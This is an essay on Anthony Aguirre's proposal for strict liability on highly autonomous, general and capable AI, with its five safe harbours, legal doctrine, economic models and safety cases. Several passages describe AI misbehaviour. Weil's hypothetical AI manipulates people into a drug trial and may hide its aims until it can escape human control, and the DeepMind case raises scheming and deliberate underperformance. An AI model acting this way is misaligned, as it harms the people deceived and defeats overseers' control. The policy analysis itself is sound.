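# Safe harbours from strict liability for AI: compute, weakness, narrowness, passivity and guaranteed safety

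## The proposal and the liability law behind it

Tort law is the part of civil law that determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. In the United States, the injured party usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. A few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, are instead subject to strict liability, which means that whoever carries them out pays for the harm however careful they were. In March 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, proposed strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems. *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, would apply it to systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once, which is roughly what Aguirre means by artificial general intelligence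 (AGI).

The ordinary rule, under which the injured party must prove fault, would apply again if a developer met any one of five conditions: the system used little computation, or it is weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed safe. Aguirre calls these conditions safe harbours, though the term can mislead because in some other areas of law a safe harbour shields a company from paying at all.

### Fault-based, strict, and joint and several liability

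Negligence is the main form of fault-based liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes it as a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injuries. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of a driver who runs somebody over to show how little the court looks at. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, and a driver who did nothing careless owes nothing. The court does not ask whether it was reasonable to drive such a large vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road.

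If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must pay, however good the cage was. This is strict liability, and it also applies to blasting. A standard jury instruction, Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, makes the blaster liable for injury that the blasting proximately causes "regardless of the amount of care used". The victim still has to prove the cause. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, reproduced by Open Casebook, homeowners sued over nearby blasting. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability but sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the blasting had damaged the houses. The Illinois instruction also has an exception for people who knew of the danger and voluntarily exposed themselves to it.

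Joint and several liability is a separate rule about who pays when more than one party is at fault. Suppose two careless drivers collide and one car hits a cyclist, causing $100,000 in losses. The court assigns 70% of the blame to the first driver and 30% to the second. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full amount from either driver, and the one who pays must recover the other's share. If the first driver has no money, the second loses an extra $70,000 and the cyclist is still fully compensated. Aguirre wants this rule for AI because so many firms contribute to a finished system.

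### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

The kind of strict liability that covers dynamite applies to activities that US courts class as "abnormally dangerous", or in older language "ultrahazardous". They usually take the test from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafts and revises it. The Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, as Maine's did. Its three versions differ on how to treat activities that are dangerous but common.

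The First Restatement required two things, as the Oregon court recalled in *Koos v. Roth*, which Justia publishes: a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and an activity that was "not a matter of common usage". The Second Restatement, in section 520 (1977), replaced this with six factors. In the plain words of Fiveable, a study guide, they come to roughly the following:

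1. There is a high risk of some harm to people or property.
2. Any harm that results is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is uncommon.
5. The activity does not suit the place where it happens.
6. The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

A court weighs all six factors together, and no single one is decisive. Section 20 of the Third Restatement returned to a two-part test. According to the text that Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. An activity that fails either part is not subject to strict liability under this test.

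Common usage began as a bar to strict liability, became one factor among six, and is now a bar again wherever courts follow the newest Restatement. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks it should be neither a bar nor a factor. The requirement that an activity be uncommon exempts every common activity, however dangerous, including hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. Shavell's search for the requirement's origin suggests that the First Restatement invented it.

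*Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) records that the drafters of the Third Restatement also stopped treating the value of an activity as a direct factor. In a state that follows the Second Restatement, an AI developer could therefore point to the diagnoses and software that its models produce. That argument has no direct place in a state that follows the Third, but there the developer escapes strict liability outright if the judge finds that building such models has become common.

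### Whether AI development meets the test

The law on civil liability for AI is not settled. When the American Law Institute announced its project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the drafting, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. Courts have since begun to hear the first suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems.

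Weil argues that courts can and should class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. The stronger half of the case is that some risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. Nobody has solved the technical problem of making advanced AI reliably do what its makers intend, so a developer can follow every known best practice and still release a system that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. That is close to the kind of risk the Restatement describes, although courts have no long accident record to judge its size by. The other half is that frontier development is not in common usage, since only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models.

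Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also works on the American Law Institute's project, gives the fullest reply in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, in the United States and abroad, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Whether the activity counts as uncommon also depends largely on how the court describes it. Training a frontier model is rare, but running or hosting one is less so, and Aguirre's scheme covers both.

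Courts have also generally refused to extend this kind of strict liability from those who use dangerous things to those who sell them. According to the Restatement, the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. This is a serious obstacle to strict liability when a criminal misuses a model, but it seems weaker for the systems Aguirre has in mind, which may do harm on their own initiative, with no wrongdoer between the developer and the victim.

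Ramakrishnan also questions where to draw the line between abnormally dangerous models and others. If a model able to attack critical infrastructure on its own is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code is too, or one that finds flaws only in simple code. Ramakrishnan sees no deep distinction among these abilities, only differences in expected harm, which negligence law already weighs more openly. Aguirre's safe harbours are in effect an attempt to draw this line in advance, and this objection applies to them wherever their terms are vague. A separate economic objection is that strict liability charges developers for all the harm they cause, although other people enjoy much of the benefit.

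None of these doctrinal obstacles binds a legislature, as Ramakrishnan accepts. A statute can declare an activity abnormally dangerous, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would do this for frontier AI. Aguirre also asks for legislation, so the scheme does not depend on persuading a court that AI passes the test.

### What Aguirre proposes

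The scheme starts from what Aguirre calls the triple intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define a strong form of each property and give examples. These include OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and o3, as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which learns games.

| Property | What counts as strong | Examples | Non-examples |
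|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or would after easy changes | Self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, performs tasks outside its deliberate training, and learns new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at its best tasks, or across a broad range of tasks if the model is general | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

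No example appears in all three rows. When Aguirre wrote, the full combination still lay largely in the future. By 2026 it had plausibly arrived. Ramakrishnan describes foundation models that form and carry out complex plans, work as programmers and research assistants, and arguably surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A statute like the one Aguirre proposes would probably apply to the leading models as soon as it took effect.

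Creating and operating a system in the intersection would count as abnormally dangerous. Those who build, provide or host it would face strict, joint and several liability, but end users would not. The liability would cover "any harms done by the model or its outputs/actions", which is broader than existing doctrine. A blaster is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous, and section 20 covers only physical harm. Read literally, Aguirre's wording would make a developer strictly liable for harm from a bad investment tip as well as from a cyberattack.

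Although the company would be liable regardless of fault, executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre proposes personal liability because lawsuits take years and tend to end in sums too small to matter to a large firm. The legislation would also specify when a judge may order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

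The five safe harbours come next in the same appendix:

- Little compute: training and operation stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps on computation that Aguirre proposes for all AI.
- Weakness: the system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which its developer intends it.
- Narrowness: the system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and its developer designed and trained it for those.
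- Passivity: the system has very little ability, even after modest modification, to act or to do complex tasks without direct human involvement.
- Guaranteed safety: a proof, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm, shows the system to be safe, secure and controllable.

The first condition is tested by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For the other conditions, the developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case.

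A weak, narrow or passive system lacks one of the three properties in the table, and lacking one is enough to qualify for a safe harbour. Aguirre's examples are a trustworthy but limited personal assistant (weak), a self-driving car (narrow) and a highly capable general system that can hardly act by itself (passive). Compute is a proxy for capability, since the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of it. The link is loose, so an efficient enough system could have all three properties at full strength and still stay below the threshold. Such a system could also qualify through a guarantee of safety, however much computation it used.

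Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also want different rules for different classes of AI. They argue that the application and the type of harm should determine whether negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation applies. The same model could then be subject to one rule in a hospital and another in a car. Aguirre's classes depend mostly on the system itself, so a developer could in principle know before release which rule applies.

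The list was new in 2025. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of the argument from February 2024, included neither strict liability nor safe harbours, even after its revision that September. It relied on licensing and on hard caps of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second for running a model, and it mentioned liability once, for developers whose systems impersonate people. The main danger it described was AI that is both general and superhuman. By March 2025, the proposal gave autonomy the same weight as generality and superhuman ability, raised the caps to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, and made liability one of its four main parts.

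### Why not leave it to fault?

Aguirre argues that ordinary liability is inadequate for the most dangerous AI systems because they are complex, nobody fully understands how they work, and many parties may have contributed to a harmful result. Fault is therefore hard to trace and to assign. In a one-page summary of its model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices, and victims cannot see it.

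Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be hard to prove but thinks negligence law can make it easier. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a distressed user towards suicide, a judge could let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, or require the developer to prove it was careful. Plaintiffs have also managed to plead specific facts. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety researchers.

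This is a good answer for plain malfunctions, but it helps much less when the harmful output looked sensible at the time or the harm passed through several firms' systems. It also does not answer Weil's point about the large car. Even with every internal document available, a court hearing a negligence case would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether anyone should have trained such a system at all.

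Aguirre treats liability as a temporary measure, writing that it is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". Its advantage is that it can be put in place quickly. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force, but developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could clarify the rule for the riskiest systems at once and leave detailed standards until later. As regulations arrive, complying with them would become the safe harbour, and weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter regulation.

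The claim that the scheme could be introduced quickly is more plausible for strict liability, which a legislature could impose in a page or two, than for the safe harbours. These need agreed definitions, accredited auditors and an agency to oversee them, and Aguirre leaves much of that work to consortia of companies, working with NGOs and government. Until that work is done, only the compute condition would be easy to use.

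Ramakrishnan agrees that regulation in advance is urgently necessary, and warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He disagrees with Aguirre about which rule should govern in the meantime. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the premise that tort law is a stopgap, arguing that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI.

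### What a developer in a safe harbour still owes

Inside a safe harbour, the developer returns to the liability that people and companies normally face for failing to take reasonable care. If the maker of a narrow medical system skips a test that any careful developer would have run, and a patient is harmed as a result, the patient can sue and win. Aguirre describes this ordinary rule as fault-based and single-party, so the patient must prove the carelessness and may have to work out which of several firms was careless.

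Ordinary US law also includes some strict liability. The Institute for Law & AI explains that under products liability, commercial sellers are strictly liable when foreseeable use of a product causes injury because of a defect in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. Whether an AI model counts as a product is debatable, but nothing in Aguirre's scheme would exempt one that does from this liability. Contract law, criminal law and industry-specific rules would also still apply, so a self-driving car would remain subject to the regulation it already faces.

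Aguirre's plan for regulation would add further duties. Under the tiers in *Keep the Future Human*, a system strong in two of the three properties needs registration before training, and an approved safety case with independent audits before deployment. An expert, general but passive model would escape strict liability but still need approval from national authorities before deployment.

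## How a safe harbour changes what developers build

A developer can take the same care under strict liability as under a fault rule and still build different things, because the two rules treat residual risk differently. Residual risk is the expected harm (its probability times its size) that remains after reasonable care. A careful developer pays for this harm under strict liability but not under a fault rule, so under a fault rule it has no financial reason to count the harm when deciding whether to build a system or how widely to deploy it. A safe harbour removes strict liability for only some systems.

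### Care and activity levels

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first worked out this difference, separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. The formulas here follow Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what a developer spends on care for each deployment of a system, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care, x₀, is the one that minimises the total cost:

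x + p(x)h

A strictly liable developer pays both terms, so it chooses x₀. Under a fault rule, the developer also chooses x₀ if courts set the standard of reasonable care there. It would gain nothing by spending more, and if it spent less it would have to pay for every accident, which costs more than meeting the standard.

The two rules differ over the number of deployments, z. If b(z) is the benefit from z deployments, their value to society is:

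b(z) − z[x₀ + p(x₀)h]

Write b′(z) for the benefit of one more deployment. The developer stops adding deployments when:

- under strict liability, b′(z) = x₀ + p(x₀)h
- under a fault rule, b′(z) = x₀

The second line omits the residual risk, p(x₀)h, so the developer deploys too much. Shavell (2018) gives the example of a car trip that costs the driver $50 in care and causes $70 in expected harm to others. The trip is worth making only if the driver values it at more than $120, but under a fault rule a careful driver will go whenever they value it at more than $50.

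Residual risk may be unusually large for AI. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) point out in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that opaque systems can increase the number of accidents that happen even though everyone behaved properly. Courts also can't observe every precaution. In Shavell's example, a construction firm might keep using an old crane because it knows that a victim would struggle to prove the firm clearly needed a new one. An AI developer could likewise run every customary test but skimp on some part of training that no outsider would think to ask about. Strict liability gives developers a reason to take these hidden precautions too.

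In the model, strict liability adds little when reasonable care removes nearly all the harm, because p(x₀)h is then close to zero and the two rules lead to almost the same decisions. The economic case for safe harbours is therefore that a system weak or narrow enough to be nearly harmless with reasonable care can return to the fault rule with little loss of safety.

Strict liability also gives potential victims less financial reason to limit their own exposure, because they expect compensation. Shavell concludes that the better rule depends on whether it is more important to control the injurer's activity or the victim's. People who depend on a power grid can do little to avoid an autonomous agent that attacks it, whereas a company that uses a narrow diagnostic tool can at least decide when to rely on it.

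### A worked example

Suppose a firm can build one of two products, and would run out of money after paying $10 billion in damages. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | General agent | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 150 | 55 |
| Cost of reasonable care | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a disaster | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | 200 | 10 |
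| Value to society | −70 | 25 |
| Firm's expected profit under a fault rule | 130 | 35 |
| Firm's expected profit under strict liability | 30 | 25 |

The value to society is earnings minus the cost of care and the expected harm, using earnings as a measure of the benefit. The careful firm builds the agent under a fault rule. It still does so under strict liability for both products, though the agent is much less attractive. A disaster would do $20 billion of harm, but the firm could lose only $10 billion, so it counts the expected harm as 100 instead of 200. The firm therefore expects to make 30 from the agent, while the expected loss to society is 70.

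If the tool has a safe harbour, the fault rule applies to it again. The firm then expects 35 from the tool and 30 from the agent, so it builds the tool. Society gets a product worth 25 instead of one worth −70. The drawback is that anyone the tool injures despite the firm's reasonable care receives no compensation.

The same safe harbour can also do damage. Suppose the agent's worst harm were $10 billion, which the firm could pay in full. The expected harm would be 100, and society would expect to gain 30 from the agent and 25 from the tool. Under strict liability for both, the firm would expect to gain the same amounts, so it would build the agent. With the safe harbour, the firm would again expect to gain 35 from the tool, so it would build the tool instead and society would lose 5.

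A safe harbour is therefore a second distortion that can offset an earlier one. In the first case, limited wealth lets the firm avoid paying for 100 of the agent's expected harm, and the safe harbour lets it avoid paying for 10 of the tool's. In the second case, the firm can pay for all the harm, so there is no earlier distortion to offset.

The offset is also small, because a safe harbour is worth only the residual risk it removes from the developer, and that risk shrinks as the sheltered product gets safer. If the agent earned 160 instead of 150, the firm would expect 40 from it and still build it, though society would expect to lose 60. Most of the change in the example comes from strict liability itself, which cuts the agent's lead over the tool from 95 to 5 before the safe harbour puts the tool ahead.

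Savings on legal costs could increase the reward for qualifying for a safe harbour. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. But the saving is uncertain, because strict liability tends to produce more claims, while each disputed claim costs more under a fault rule.

The example also leaves out benefits to people who do not pay for the product. If the original agent brought them another 100, society would expect to gain 30 from it, and the safe harbour would again lead the firm to the wrong choice. Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise such benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave developers with a strong reason to block particular useful abilities. A strictly liable developer might refuse to provide code that most users want for innocent purposes, because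 a criminal could misuse it. Only a subsidy aimed at that ability would change that decision, and administering it would take great expertise. This is a good objection to strict liability for misuse, but it is weaker where the agent does harm on its own initiative, since the developer can suppress that behaviour without refusing anyone a useful service.

### Can a court judge the decision to build?

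The model assumes that courts applying a fault rule examine how carefully someone acted, but not whether they should have engaged in the activity at all, as in Weil's example of the large car. Weil therefore expects a developer that ran the standard tests to escape liability if a user gets around the safeguards and runs a huge internet scam, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The responsible decision might have been to wait for better methods, and only strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm that resulted from not waiting.

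Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that it can be negligent to do something that nobody can do safely enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would forgive a developer for releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that its behaviour was impossible to predict, and found no AI case in which a developer had tried that defence. Developers in those cases argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

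If Ramakrishnan is right, a fault rule could do better than the safe harbour in both versions of the example. A court that knew the figures would find it unreasonable to release the first agent, since its expected harm exceeds its benefits. The firm would then be liable for any disaster, so it would expect 30 from the agent and 35 from the tool, and would build the tool. The court would find it reasonable to release the second agent, so the firm would build it.

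But the court would have to know that the chance of disaster was 1% and the harm $20 billion. Shavell argues that negligence claims against whole activities are rare because courts lack this kind of information. Courts do make such judgments about drugs, as Ramakrishnan says, but they can draw on clinical trials and records of side effects. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by general agents. A developer would therefore have reason to hope that the jury would focus on how the developer had tested the agent, and might build it because of that hope.

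### Firms too poor to pay

For the largest harms, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give developers less incentive to take care than a fault rule. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release if the other is more profitable. Under a fault rule, choosing the safer release may persuade a jury that the developer was not negligent, and so save the company.

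A second example from Ramakrishnan gives the costs of three safety programmes for a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in harm. The last two columns are calculated by adding each programme's cost to the expected harm and to the firm's expected loss under strict liability, respectively.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to firm |
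|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable firm would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan expects a fault rule to give the firm a significant incentive to do more. It would if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the firm would spend $50 million to avoid liability rather than bear an expected $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the firm would save money by not complying, since the programme would cost $200 million and the firm expects to lose only $60 million by being negligent. Like strict liability, a fault rule fails once adequate care costs more than the firm has at stake.

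This argument still counts against Aguirre's scheme, since the scheme applies strict liability to the systems most likely to bankrupt their makers. But the fault rule also has a drawback if courts do not judge the decision to build. In the earlier example, it would raise the firm's expected profit from the agent from 30 to 130. The rule may make a developer more careful without stopping it from building a system that nobody should build.

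Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may take larger risks while the lawsuit is pending, because only a very large profit could keep it in business. This warning applies to both rules, though he thinks the problem is somewhat less serious under negligence.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter harm beyond what a company and its insurers can pay. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, so the developer would have no greater financial reason to prevent two million deaths than one million. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the uninsurable risk it created as well as for the injury.

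Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates others into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A system with the same fault that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The injured participants' lawsuit would let a court award damages for that larger danger.

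The method depends on how often near misses occur. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, and with only ten they can cover up to ten times that amount. Even ten would be enough for the first agent in the worked example. Its 1% chance of disaster would imply 0.1 expected near misses, and an extra $1 billion in damages for each would add $100 million to the firm's expected costs, which equals the expected harm its limited wealth had let it ignore. The agent's expected profit would fall from $30 million to −$70 million, so the firm would build the tool even without a safe harbour.

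In this respect punitive damages are a more precise remedy than a safe harbour, because they target the dangerous product directly. But they require much more of the court, which must estimate the probability and size of a harm that did not happen. The systems Weil fears most, which hide their aims until they can act on them, are also the least likely to produce warnings. Weil concedes that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve advanced systems before release, as they do drugs.

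### Insurance

Insurance need not weaken the incentive to take care. In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can observe care charges a premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)h, so a developer that takes more care pays less. An insurer that cannot observe care normally leaves part of the loss uninsured, so the developer still takes care to avoid paying for that part.

But a developer that cannot pay for the worst case has little reason to buy full cover. For the first agent in the example, a fair premium would be 200, while the firm expects to lose only 100 without insurance. If a law required full cover, the firm would expect a net loss of 70 from the agent and drop it. Compulsory insurance would correct the firm's choice if an insurer were willing to sell the policy.

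That is doubtful for catastrophes. Weil notes that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to do before they could set the required cover. Insurers would need similar estimates to set premiums, and the science of testing models would have to advance to provide them. Shavell notes that insurance also usually relies on pooling many independent risks. One car accident does not make another more likely elsewhere, but thousands of copies of one AI model could fail in the same way on the same day. Insurance is therefore likely to work best for narrow systems with long accident records. Under Aguirre's scheme, these systems need it least because they can return to the fault rule.

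The United States dealt with nuclear power differently. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to recover damages but caps what plant operators must pay. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but is wrong for AI, where the aim is to make developers take catastrophic risk seriously. A $10 billion cap would affect a rich developer's choices in the same way that having only $10 billion affects the firm in the example.

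### What developers would rather not know

When a company tests its product and finds a danger, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to show that the product caused their injury. The evidence can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may bring punitive damages. This is why Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for risks. The same problem arises with toxic chemicals, but it is more serious for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that society depends on them to find out what their systems can do.

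Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only slightly weaken a developer's incentive to avoid leaving evidence. A plaintiff would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but such evidence would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence about causation would become more dangerous to the developer, because causation would be most of what the plaintiff still had to prove. For example, a developer might be able to offer a model through its own servers, which keep logs, or publish it for anyone to run. If a criminal uses the published copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. Strict liability and a fault rule both reward the developer for choosing the release that leaves less evidence, but under a fault rule the developer must also worry that a jury will find the choice careless.

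The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the problem worse. A developer that noticed and reported a near miss would invite a claim for the catastrophe it might have become, so fewer near misses might come to light, and the method works only if they are frequent.

Legislatures could respond by penalising ignorance. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers that harm someone should pay extra damages if they failed to look for the harm, failed to disclose it, or did not employ independent investigators. Directors who had hired no such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and give independent parties the power to check their work.

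Safe harbours can encourage some developers to test their systems, because most require a safety case and developers who qualify face a lighter rule than strict liability. Developers of autonomous general agents that could never qualify don't get this incentive, although these are the systems the public most needs tested.

### Fairness to careful developers

Strict liability can also seem unjust. A developer may follow every known safety practice, spend more on testing than its rivals, and still have to pay for an accident that nobody knew how to prevent. One alternative would keep liability based on fault but require the developer to prove it had taken care in every case, not only after an obvious malfunction. That would help victims without making a blameless company pay.

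The main reply is that somebody must bear the loss, and if the careful developer does not, an equally careful bystander will. The bystander had no say in whether the system was built and has no share in its profits. Compensation also need not imply blame. A blasting company that pays for a broken window has not necessarily done anything wrong. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, both the law and ordinary moral thought are divided about when justice requires fault, so this exchange is unlikely to settle the matter.

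The reply is weaker for punitive damages. American courts normally reserve these for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, but Weil would impose them for creating an uninsurable risk. A careful developer could then have to pay for a disaster that never happened, and the payment would exceed any bystander's loss.

Safe harbours make strict liability less unfair to developers, who can choose to build a system for which care is a complete defence to a negligence claim. But they shift some of the unfairness to victims. If systems from two equally careful companies caused two people the same injury, only the person hurt by the system outside the safe harbour would be sure to have a claim that doesn't require proof of fault.

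## How a safe harbour is claimed and lost

Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer applies for a safe harbour by submitting a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. Until one of them approves the case, the developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system remains strictly liable.

In the appendixes to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, low compute is the only safe harbour that a developer can claim just by supplying credible estimates. The developer has to estimate the Training Compute, including the computation behind any other models that produced training data, and the fastest rate at which the system will run. Aguirre does not say who would judge whether the estimates are credible.

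### Who has to prove what

Today, an injured person who wants strict liability applied to a new technology must persuade a court that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Aguirre would instead require developers to show that a powerful model is safe enough not to be classed as abnormally dangerous. If tests left it unclear whether a system can act by itself, its developer would not get the safe harbour for passive systems.

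Aguirre leaves later norms to settle how a court should treat a developer that never claimed a safe harbour and whose system then harms someone. Suppose an AI office assistant whose maker never sought approval wipes a hospital's records. The hospital will argue that the assistant is general, capable and autonomous, while the maker will argue that it performs below human experts. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Putting the burden on the hospital would mean that the maker lost little by skipping the safety case, but putting it on the maker could force any software company to prove in court that its product is not AGI.

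A sensible compromise would require the hospital to show that the assistant plausibly has all three properties. The maker would then have to prove that the assistant lacks one of them, using only tests the maker ran before the accident. A company with an obviously limited product would rarely have to prove this, because the hospital would usually fail at the first step. Allowing only earlier tests would give developers a reason to test early, and it would reduce the role of hired experts. Matthew Scherer warns in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that lawyers with enough money can easily find a qualified expert to support their side.

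### What goes into a safety case

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. Aircraft and car makers also use them. A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also states the conditions of use under which the claim holds.

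The closest public precedent for a safe-harbour application is a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The table lists the parts of the safety case and the main faults they found.

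| Part | DeepMind's safety case | Faults the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | No definition of "severe harm" |
| Argument | Severe harm would take both expert-level stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model lacks at least one | Ordinary errors have caused severe harm without any stealth |
| Evidence | Poor results on tasks that stand in for real sabotage | Weak support for claims about real use, and no proof that the model was not underperforming on purpose |
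| Conditions of use | Use inside the company | No account of which staff, tools or oversight, and no justified period of validity |

The fault in the conditions of use would probably matter most to a court. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the memory, tools and other software around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If such a system later caused harm, the parties could argue for months over whether it was the system that had been approved.

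DeepMind had to show that a model without certain abilities could not do severe harm. As a counter-example, the reviewers point to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and needed only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls to do so. A developer claiming a safe harbour for a weak or passive system would only have to show that the system lacks the relevant abilities, because the legislature would already have decided that such systems deserve the milder rule. The CrowdStrike example is therefore a stronger objection to the list of safe harbours than to any one developer's claim, since a weak system with the wrong access could also do great damage.

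It was unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the case to deploy the model or had written it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard required for deployment. They praised the case's clear structure and regarded its gaps as typical of the field.

Feakins and colleagues find a similar problem in a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which links evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with no argument in between. A developer would need to explain why a model that fails a set of hacking tests could not carry out a real attack. More broadly, they complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development and argue that a system is safe because testing found nothing bad. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they rely mainly on the design decisions they made during development.

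This complaint is strongest for narrow systems, because tests of the finished system cannot show that the developer designed and trained it specifically for its tasks. To prove this, the developer would need records from the start of the project.

### Three other designs

Nine years before Aguirre, Scherer proposed a very similar scheme. A new government agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban anything. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while everyone in the chain behind an uncertified commercial system would be strictly, jointly and severally liable. To get certification, a developer would give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests.

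A developer has to build and run a system before writing a safety case, and under Aguirre's scheme the developer would presumably be strictly liable for any harm in the meantime. Scherer would exempt tests before approval if they follow the agency's rules for closed environments. Those rules might bar network connections and robots. Under Scherer's scheme, if every firm behind a certified system is insolvent, a victim who has proved negligence could claim the unpaid damages from a public fund, although a fund sized for expected claims would probably not cover a catastrophe.

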